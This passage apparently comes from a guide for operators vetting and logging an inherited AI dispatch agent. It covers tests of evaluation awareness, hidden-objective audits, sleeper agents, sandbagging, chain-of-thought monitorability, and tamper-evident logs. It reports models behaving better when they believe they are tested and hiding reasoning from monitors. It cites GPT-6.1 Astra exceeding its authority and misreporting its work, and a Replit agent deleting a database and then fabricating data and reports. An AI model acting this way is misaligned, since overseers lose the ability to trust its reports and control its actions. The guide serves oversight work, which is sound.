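| 20% | 1.1% | 81% |

A good test of an agent's intentions is one that ill-meaning agents usually fail. Making the test easier for well-meaning agents hardly helps, because nearly all of them already pass. Operators learn much more from a failure than from a pass, though most agents that fail the weakest tests are still well-meaning.

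An ill-meaning agent that passes the weakest test because the test never touches its hidden aim, or because the agent recognises the test, will pass again for the same reason. Nine more passes then add almost nothing. If each run instead had a separate 10% chance of catching an ill-meaning agent, ten passes would lower the 5% chance that the agent is ill-meaning to about 2%. The company would do better to follow the first pass with one different test that ill-meaning agents pass only 20% of the time. A pass on both would lower the chance to just under 1%, provided that whatever got the agent through the first test doesn't help it with the second.

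All these figures are guesses. The 5% matters, but the chance that an ill-meaning agent passes is the hardest figure to justify, because nobody has a large collection of real agents whose hidden aims are known.

### When the model recognises the test

An agent with bad intentions is more likely to pass a test if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this ability, called evaluation awareness, during part of the training of the company's o3 model. The researchers gave successive versions of the model tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. The share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This part of the training was meant to improve the model's abilities, came before any safety training, and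 included no alignment tests.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes experiments that Apollo worked on with OpenAI. Hobbhahn reports that when the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, it covertly broke rules more often, and when they inserted such remarks, it did so less often. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on thinking it was being tested. Neither change accounted for all of the misbehaviour, and Hobbhahn offers several possible reasons, including that the researchers could edit only the visible part of the model's reasoning.

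Models are also good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent work, some from tests and some from real use. The models' AUC, the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best. These results do not show how often models doing ordinary work consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested.

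A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so discarding the runs in which it mentions a test may not remove every run in which it recognised one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Yet the researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The strength of this internal signal was almost unrelated to whether an answer mentioned a test.

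Training can also change how often a model mentions tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that one stage of an open model's training sharply reduced such remarks, and a later stage brought them back.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour in general. In OpenAI's study, reasoning about tests increased during the training run, but bad behaviour stayed about as common. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. One of OpenAI's scenarios tested whether the model would falsify records. Between the end of that training run and the model's release, misbehaviour in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about how someone might monitor or score the model fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had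 become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

An agent can also look worse than it is if it breaks a rule because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. This may have happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. AISI switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests and noted that awareness of the simulation could have affected the results. It still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right.

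The freight company learns less from a pass the more often its agent would recognise a test. Suppose ill-meaning agents always pass a test they recognise and pass 20% of the time when they don't. If they recognise it half the time, they pass 60% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of a harmful aim from 5% to 3.1%, compared with 1.1% if they never recognise it.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but this takes time. Hobbhahn recalls that his team had to rewrite a test scenario because the model would not accept their invented successor system as real. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The freight company can more easily study the agent's choices in real work with small sums at stake. Such work has no test cues, but the agent may still behave well because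 it has little to gain from misbehaving.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can estimate how well an audit works by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking people who don't know the aim to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Four other teams then investigated the model to find its objective.

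Three of the four teams found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed. This is discouraging for most operators. The freight company has its agent's weights, but the engineers' training data may be gone.

Later audits cover more kinds of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, made by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of training each behaviour in and two ways of training the model not to admit it. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

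An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it, sometimes with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text rather than replying as a chat assistant.

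Tools that read or altered the models' activations did less well overall, though they helped with some models. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

One of the more successful tools had the target model write what a user might say next. The model that flattered Anthropic's staff tended to invent users who said they worked there, which gave the investigator a lead. The freight company could try this on its own agent to see whether one carrier's name keeps coming up. It would then have to check the lead against real bookings, since the carrier might have been the old firm's largest partner.

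Auditors find it particularly hard to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave investigators a mixture of normal models and models trained to underperform under certain conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators who could only exchange messages with the models couldn't identify the underperforming ones.

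These success rates reveal little about false alarms, because every AuditBench model had something to find and the investigator always made ten guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that could report that a model had no hidden behaviour. It examined 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model whose instructions forbade it to deny having a goal. The auditor correctly reported that there was nothing to find only 8% of the time. Usually it reported a vague aim, such as keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, it was correct about half the time.

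An accusation from an auditor with a 92% false alarm rate would raise an operator's estimate of the probability of a hidden aim from 5% to only about 5.4%, even if the auditor never missed a real one. An operator who commissions an audit should therefore ask what the auditor reports about models known to be normal. A specific accusation that the operator can test is worth more than a general one.

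### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A hidden behaviour is harder to find if it appears only under a particular condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

Detection has improved since then. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers used such a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. They also cite a 2025 study in which narrow fine-tuning left readable traces in a model's activations. Kaplan mentions a method from the same year that asks a model the same set of questions over time and compares its answers, which requires no access to the model's internals.

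But in all this work, researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. A fixed set of questions can also miss behaviour that appears only under a condition none of them includes. If the dispatch agent behaves differently only for payments above $50,000, a hundred tests at $5,000 won't reveal it.

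### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An operator who can read it may catch a plan before the agent carries it out. If the dispatch agent writes that it must give the friend's carrier this load, the company doesn't need statistics to detect the favouritism.

Finding a plan to misbehave in an agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence of its intentions than finding none. Kaplan cites an experiment in which trainers penalised a model whenever a monitor found misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

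Stated reasoning has also become less informative in at least one leading model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI measures monitorability by how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both normally and under conditions that encouraged it to avoid detection.

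OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings may be true, since a model can misbehave less often and also reveal less when it does. However, if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI says that the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told it to try, and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

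The reasoning of future models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model process information repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried mainly that other companies would adopt the design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

### Internal readings and the agent's own answers

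An operator with the model's weights can also look inside the model for signs that its disposition has changed. Kaplan trained small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared these internal readings with the models' behaviour. As the harmful share grew, the readings from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, shifted steadily, but its answers hardly changed until nine tenths of the advice was harmful.

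The model normally reasons before it answers. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's answers shifted along with the internal readings. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it didn't seem to be hiding a bad plan. Somehow the reasoning step kept the changed tendency out of the answers, and even filling that step with meaningless text seemed to have part of the same effect.

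Kaplan tested only two small models, and only one of them, Qwen, reasons before it answers, but the lesson is easy to apply. An operator should test an agent with reasoning on and off, particularly if staff might later turn it off to save money. The operator should also compare the results with those of the agent's original base model, if known. Running the test twice on the base model first will show how much the scores vary by chance.

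The operator can also ask the agent what it is trying to do. Kaplan puts little trust in the answer, because the same weights that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself. AuditBench partly supports this view. Many of its models readily admitted their hidden behaviours at first but rarely did so after the researchers trained them not to.

Admissions can be false as well. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' activations to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The freight company should still ask the agent about hidden aims, since asking takes a minute. If the agent says it was told to prefer a certain carrier, the company can look for that instruction. The company learns almost nothing from a denial, because nearly every agent would deny having a hidden aim.

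### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in testing. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on describing its work to users.

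Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, and that it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. We would expect both behaviours if the model aimed to finish its task almost regardless of the consequences. That aim might also explain the misreporting, if training had rewarded the model for appearing to finish. But the model could also have misreported its actions because it was bad at keeping track of them.

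OpenAI didn't know the cause either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to investigate it and to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. It could decide against release without knowing the model's aims, because the tendencies were bad enough under any explanation.

An operator can run a small version of the same test by comparing what an agent reports with what it did. If the dispatch agent says it asked three carriers for a price, the company's email server should have a record of three enquiries.

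### Whether intention is the wrong worry

Many engineers would say that an unfamiliar agent is more likely to lose money by mistyping an account number, or by obeying a false instruction hidden in an email, than by pursuing a secret aim. Reid and colleagues list several ordinary weaknesses of language models, including inventing answers and losing track of long tasks. By contrast, the models in the audits had hidden aims because researchers had put them there. A payment limit caps losses whether the cause is a mistake, a hijacker or the agent's own plan, so studying the agent's motives could take time away from such safeguards.

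This is mostly right about what to do first. The company should read the agent's instructions, clean out its memory and limit its payments before it commissions an audit for hidden objectives.

But random errors and deliberate misdirection can cause different losses, even at the same failure rate. If an agent misdirects one payment in 1,000 at random, the company can expect to lose about 0.1% of the money it pays out. If the agent always picks the largest of each 1,000 payments and sends it to the same person, the company could lose far more. That person also won't complain, as people who receive payments by mistake tend to.

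Some recent failures were neither errors nor hijackings, and an operator who had considered only those two causes would have missed them. In AISI's simulations, Astra reasoned that an act was out of scope and then did it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a test assignment.

Some checks for bias are also quick. The company could compare the friend's prices with rivals' prices in an afternoon, which could reveal a biased model, a biased instruction or an out-of-date price list.

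## Keeping a log that can be believed

The freight company can check the dispatch agent's reports against its actions only if something other than the agent recorded those actions. The old firm's log is little help because it lists 400 bookings without showing what the agent had read beforehand or who could edit the file. The company can't fix that log, but it can start a better one the day it takes over.

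### What an entry should contain

A good log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct an action months later. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes a record of why the agent believed it should act, whether it had permission and what it did. An agent could make a payment within its limit and record it accurately, but send it to the wrong account because an email contained a false account number. A reviewer would see nothing wrong with that payment if the log left out the email.

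The company might record a $4,200 payment to a carrier as follows.

| What to record | Example | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and its source | "Pay approved carriers after delivery," version 4, written by the finance manager | Instruction file |
| Versions | Hashes of the weights and instructions, harness version 2.3 | Harness |
| Information received | Emailed invoice 8841, a delivery receipt, and an account number from a memory note dated 12 January | Harness |
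| Approval | A finance clerk approved the payment at 14:01 | Approval system |
| Tool call and its arguments | At 14:02, send $4,200 to the account ending 4471 | Payment system |
| Result | "Accepted," with a reference number | Payment system |
| Outside effect | $4,200 left the company's account the next morning | Bank statement |

The bank statement arrives a day late, so it belongs in a new entry that refers to the first. "Accepted" means only that the payment system took the request. Rampalli's proposal builds on one by Mih, in which a record may mark an effect as confirmed only if it includes a hash of the response. Mih's format also requires a record when a system blocks an action or the action times out. If the agent tried eleven times to pay an unapproved carrier and the payment system refused each time, a log of successful payments would omit those attempts, which a reader most needs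 to see.

The log should also keep the exact text the model received and produced, since running the agent again may give a different output, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

Two parties' records are easier to match when they share reference numbers. In *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), the agent making a request assigns it a number, and the recipient repeats that number in its reply. Hood would also give an agent a new identity whenever its ownership changes, so the dispatch agent's records from before and after the sale would be easy to tell apart.

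### The agent's own account

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't recover the data. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

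Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, but many of the other details come from Lemkin's posts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin also wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and lied about a software test.

The agent's answer about the rollback made the damage sound worse than it was, so an operator can't assume that an agent's mistakes about its own work will always make it look better. The agent also said it had panicked, which is weak evidence of why it ran the command. The database's own record of commands and its list of saved versions would have been much better evidence of what happened and what Lemkin could recover.

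An independent record comes from a system the agent cannot alter. The freight company can send every tool call through a gateway, a separate program that passes the call on and logs it. The agent should not have a password that lets it edit the log. The bank and the carriers also keep records, which are even better because neither the agent nor the company's staff can change them.

The agent's summaries and written reasoning are still worth keeping if they are labeled as the agent's own account, because they may explain a choice that the tool calls don't.

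### Chaining entries with hashes

Even if the agent can't alter the log, an administrator might. A hash chain, which uses the same kind of hash that identifies a model file, makes such changes detectable.

1. The logging software starts with a fixed value, h_0.
2. When it writes the first entry, it hashes h_0 and the entry together to get h_1.
3. It continues in the same way, so that h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.
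4. To check the log, a reader recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

Suppose somebody changes the amount in the second of three entries. The table uses invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book carrier A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Pay carrier A $4,200 (changed to $2,400) | b402 | 19fd |
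| 3. Book carrier B | e85a | 60c7 |

A reader who recalculates the second hash gets 19fd, but the log still contains b402. If the forger replaces that hash too, the third one no longer matches. But the forger can recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards, which takes a computer a few seconds even for a very long log, and then every hash will match. To detect the change, the reader needs a copy of a later hash that the forger couldn't replace.

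Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If somebody removes the last ten entries from a log of 1,000, the other 990 still form a valid chain, and no hash in it shows that entry 991 ever existed.

The company can protect itself against both by sending the newest hash to an outside witness, for example by emailing it to its accountant every evening. If the accountant has h_1000, the company can't produce a matching log after deleting or changing any of the first 1,000 entries. Somebody could still rewrite entries made since the last email, so it makes sense to send a hash after each large payment as well.

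In Hood's scheme, each record carries a signature that covers the previous record's hash, so a forger would need the signing key. But the key holder can still rewrite the chain, and signatures don't show that the latest records are missing. Rampalli therefore distinguishes a chained log from an "anchored" one, for which an outside log has issued a receipt that others can verify. The verifiable execution traces that Grigor and colleagues describe also rely on outside proof of each step.

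### Checking one entry without the whole log

Suppose a carrier wants to confirm that the company recorded its payment correctly. With a hash chain, it would have to read other entries, which might contain its competitors' prices. A Merkle tree lets it check its own payment without reading those entries.

The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. The company lodges the root with its accountant. If the log has eight entries and the carrier's payment is the third, the company gives the carrier:

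- the third entry
- the hash of the fourth entry
- the combined hash of the first two entries
- the combined hash of the last four entries

The carrier hashes its own entry, the third, and combines the result with the hash of the fourth. It combines that with the hash of the first two entries, then with the hash of the last four. If the final hash matches the accountant's root, the carrier knows its entry was in the log when the company lodged the root, without having seen anyone else's entry.

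Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. For a log with a million entries, the carrier needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. However, the carrier can't tell from its own proof whether the log leaves out other payments.

### What hashing cannot fix

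Rampalli warns in "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty" that a valid record shows only that nobody changed it after the software wrote it. If a thief emails a false account number and the agent uses it, the log will preserve the false number. If somebody tampers with the logging software so that it writes $4,200 when the agent sends $42,000, every hash will still match. The company could catch the wrong amount by checking its bank statement, but to catch the false account number it would have to ask the carrier, using contact details it already had.

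Hashing also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a former engineer still has a password for the payment system, he could make a payment without going through the gateway. Hood would treat a missing link in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission, but this payment wouldn't create one. The company can find it by checking the bank statement for payments with no matching log entry. It should check payments of every size, since a thief who knows that small payments go unchecked will make small ones.

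A witness is useless if the person who writes the log also controls the witness. An administrator who runs both the log and the server that stores its hashes can rewrite both, or show one version to the auditor and another to the carrier. The company should choose a witness, such as an accountant or an insurer, who can't be given orders by the administrator and has something to lose by helping with a forgery. Two unconnected witnesses would be better, because the administrator would have to persuade both to help.

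If the old firm never lodged any hashes, the company can't rule out that somebody altered the records of the 400 bookings before the sale. It should still hash the old log on the first day and lodge the result. If it later sues the seller over a hidden loss, it can show that it hasn't altered the log since that day.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

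The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise. The EU AI Act calls these organisations "deployers" and uses "operator" for a wider group that includes importers and distributors.

These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

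A dispatch agent that books trucks from other companies probably isn't a high-risk system, though one that assigns jobs to individual drivers based on their behaviour might be. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, so a company can have the required logging and still be unable to prove that nobody edited the log. It also doesn't require a high-risk action to have an identifier for the check that authorised it, so Hood overstates the law in claiming that a missing identifier would in itself be a compliance failure.

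Standards bodies are drafting requirements for these logs. ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. A European counterpart, EN 18229-1, had reached the earlier stage of public enquiry, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British edition of that draft.

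The IETF's work on signed records of agents' actions is at an earlier stage. The proposals by Hood, Rampalli and Mih are all individual drafts, which anyone can submit and the IETF doesn't endorse. Such drafts expire after six months unless replaced. Hood's was due to expire on 22 November 2026 and Rampalli's on 6 January 2027. Rampalli's draft relies on a separate IETF draft for outside logs that issue receipts. An operator can use these documents as checklists, but a seller's claim that a product complies with one isn't a reason to pay extra for it.

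### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A detailed log of the dispatch agent's work will contain drivers' names, bank accounts and private emails. EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, according to a provision in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). So the company may have to delete a driver's details while keeping the rest of the log. If the details are part of a chained entry, deleting them will make the chain fail its check.

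The company can avoid this by storing personal details in a separate file and putting only their hash in the chain. It can then delete the details without touching the chain. However, someone can recover short or predictable details from an ordinary hash by guessing. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Rampalli recommends adding a salt, a random value that the software hashes together with the details. If the salt is long and the company deletes it along with the details, nobody can feasibly recover them by guessing. A lawyer should still check whether the remaining hash counts as personal data.

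Trade secrets are easier to protect from the witness, who needs only a hash and never sees prices or customer names. A Merkle proof lets the company show a carrier or a court a single entry without revealing the others. But an auditor who wants to know why the agent chose one carrier over another will need to see the competing prices, so the company may have to ask for a confidentiality agreement. If a supplier refuses to let a customer log its product's hidden instructions, the customer can at least ask for a hash of them to detect changes.

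Rampalli notes that openly recording why the system blocked an action may also help an attacker who is testing the system's limits. The company could tell the requester only that it refused the payment, and keep the reason in a restricted part of the log.

Storage is cheap for a small agent. If each of the company's 2,000 bookings a year produced 500 kilobytes of text, the log would grow by one gigabyte a year. Costs rise when an agent handles images or does long tasks, partly because many harnesses send the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes, saving the full input every time takes 12.75 megabytes, while saving only the new text takes 0.5. The log can identify the earlier text by its hash, so a reader can still reconstruct exactly what the model received.

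The company can also keep some records for less time than others. It might delete the full text of routine price enquiries after six months, if no law requires it to keep them longer, but keep payment records for several years. Whoever sets these periods should consider how long a problem could go unnoticed. If the agent is favouring the friend's carrier, the rejected quotes are the best evidence, so the company would need to keep them for as long as the payment records.

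## Reviewing what the agent did

A trustworthy log helps the freight company only if somebody reads it. The dispatch agent makes about 2,000 bookings a year, each with its emails, quotes and payments, so nobody has time to read the whole log. The company has to decide when to check the agent's work, which bookings to read, and how much to rely on software to read them.

### Before, during and after

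The company can approve an action before the agent takes it, monitor the agent during a task, or review the record afterwards.

| When | Example | What the check can still prevent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A clerk confirms each payment before the bank receives it | The harm itself, even if nobody could undo it | Errors that the request doesn't show, and patterns across many requests |
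| Monitoring during a task | Software pauses the agent when it pays a new account twice in an hour | The rest of the task | Harm from the steps already taken |
| Review afterwards | A manager reads some of last week's bookings | Repeats, and losses the company can still recover | A first loss that is final |

Suppose a thief's email has put a false account number into the agent's memory. A clerk who sees only "$4,200 to an approved carrier" will approve the payment, but might stop it if the screen also showed that the account number changed yesterday. A monitor could block the second payment. If someone reviews the agent's work the next morning, the bank might still be able to recall the money, and the company could correct the memory entry.

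If the agent favours the friend's carrier, whoever approves the bookings is unlikely to notice, because each booking looks reasonable by itself. Somebody has to compare many bookings to see the pattern.

Reviewers also need the power to act. Reid and colleagues recommend letting them stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Otherwise reviewers can approve what the agent does but can't intervene when it goes wrong.

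### Which sessions to read

A session is one task from start to finish, such as a single booking. If 1% of sessions contain a fault and a reviewer reads 100 at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them is faulty. Reading 299 reduces that chance to 5%. If only one session in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain no faulty sessions about 90% of the time.

These figures hold only if the reader notices every fault. If she notices half of them, the chance of finding none in 100 sessions rises from 37% to 61%.

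The company can find more faults by reading risky sessions first. Suppose that 200 of the year's 2,000 bookings involve a large payment or a new bank account, and that these contain 16 of the year's 20 faults. If somebody reads 100 of the 200, the chance of finding none of the 16 faults is well below one in a thousand.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reviewing other sessions too, such as those with tool errors, those that nearly ran out of steps, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. If a booking that normally takes twelve steps took four, the agent may have skipped the insurance check. Reviewers can get through more sessions by reading only the start and end of some, but they should read others in full.

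Choosing by risk works only if the company has guessed correctly where the faults are. If the agent favours the friend's carrier on small, routine loads, the company could read every large payment for years without noticing. A random sample gives every session a chance of being read. It also lets the company estimate the overall fault rate, whereas the company can't infer much about the other 1,800 bookings from a rate of 8% among the risky ones. A thief who keeps payments small to escape checking also can't predict which sessions will be drawn at random.

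If staff can read 400 sessions a year, they might choose 300 by risk and 100 at random. The exact split matters less than continuing the random reviews when staff are busy and those reviews seem most like a waste of time.

### What human reviewers miss

A clerk who has to approve 240 requests in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, even without breaks. Reid and colleagues describe what tends to happen under such a load. Reviewers trust the system's output too much and stop forming their own view of the task, which psychologists call automation bias. Repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

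Reid and colleagues don't say how large these effects are, but older research in other fields gives some idea. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that users were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when given wrong advice than when given none. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

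The second result is more worrying for an operator with a good agent, because a reviewer may be less likely to notice a mistake as mistakes become rarer. Reading a payment request is not much like searching a picture, so the exact figures won't carry over, but both tasks involve looking for something that almost never appears.

Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the freight company's clerk catches 14 of 20 false account numbers, the clerk is probably missing about three in ten errors of that kind. The company must make sure a planted payment can't go through if the clerk approves it. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since it makes errors less rare. In a 2007 follow-up to the luggage experiment, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback improved people's later searches.

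The company can also reduce the load by letting software approve small, reversible actions and keeping people for large or unusual ones. It can cap approvals per person and slow the agent down when the queue exceeds the cap. Reid and colleagues suggest having people do some of the work themselves to keep up their skills, so a dispatcher might make one booking in twenty by hand. They offer these as sensible controls but give no measurements of how well each works.

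### Automated reviewers and rare faults

A language model can read every session, which no human reviewer could. But when faults are rare, even an accurate automated reviewer will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and the reviewer catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It will flag 9 bad sessions and about 200 good ones, so only about 4% of the sessions it flags are bad.

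The reviewer is still useful because it leaves people with 209 sessions to read instead of 10,000. But a manager who treats each alarm as proof of misconduct will be wrong about 96% of the time. Staff who open twenty false alarms in a row may also start dismissing alarms without reading them, much as they approve payments by reflex.

Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a reviewer's alarms far more than catching the last bad session does. With 10 bad sessions and about 10,000 good ones, a reviewer that caught all 10 but flagged 2% of the good sessions would raise 210 alarms, 10 of them real. If it caught 9 and flagged only 0.2% of the good sessions, it would raise about 29 alarms, and nearly a third would be real.

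The company could also have another reviewer check the 209 alarms. If this reviewer had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 12 alarms would remain, 8 of them real. Two copies of one model would tend to misread the same sessions, so their mistakes would not be independent. Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may also share the errors of the agent it is judging, or be too agreeable towards it.

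*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating on missed cases when events are rare and serious, such as a coding agent deleting a database. People can check a handful of alarms by hand, but they can't check an event that the software never flagged. Planted faults are again the practical way to measure how many the reviewer misses. In the example above, only one of the 9,791 unflagged sessions is bad, so reading 100 of them would almost certainly turn up nothing.

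### Finding the step that went wrong

When an alarm is real, the company needs to know what caused the failure. Finding the cause is called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error made the system fail. It distinguishes step accuracy, the share of cases in which a method finds that step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it finds which of several agents was responsible. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may have taken many steps.

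*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways of having a language model read the logs of failed tasks to identify the agent responsible. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best, with an accuracy of 51 to 55%. Repeatedly halving the part of the log to search was 30 to 52% accurate, and going through the log step by step was 26 to 35% accurate. Random guessing would have been right 12 to 29% of the time.

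Models do much worse at finding the step that caused the failure. *DoVer* (2025) reran the test with clearer instructions, which helped considerably, but step accuracy was still only about 20% with GPT-5. The labels may be part of the problem. The researchers relabelled the cases, looking for failures that could reasonably be traced to more than one step, and concluded that uncertain labels can distort the measured accuracy.

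GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better. But the *Mechanistic Study*, from October 2026, still describes performance as poor. It examines whether models lack the ability or have the information internally but fail to include it in their answers.

The tests are also easier than real reviews, because every log came from a task already known to have failed, while an operator usually has to discover the failure first. For now, a model's explanation of what went wrong can suggest where to investigate, but it is too unreliable for deciding whom to blame.

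Operators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the task. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), *DoVer* changes the suspected step and checks whether the failure disappears. The freight company could replay a bad payment with the correct account number in a copy of its systems. If the agent then pays the right carrier, the false number was at least part of the cause.

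### What transcripts reveal that scores hide

A transcript is the record of one session, including what the model received, what it wrote and which tools it used. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of them from well-known tests of AI agents and compared their findings with reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. They found many successes that were not what they seemed:

- Agents in security tests found the answers in online blogs.
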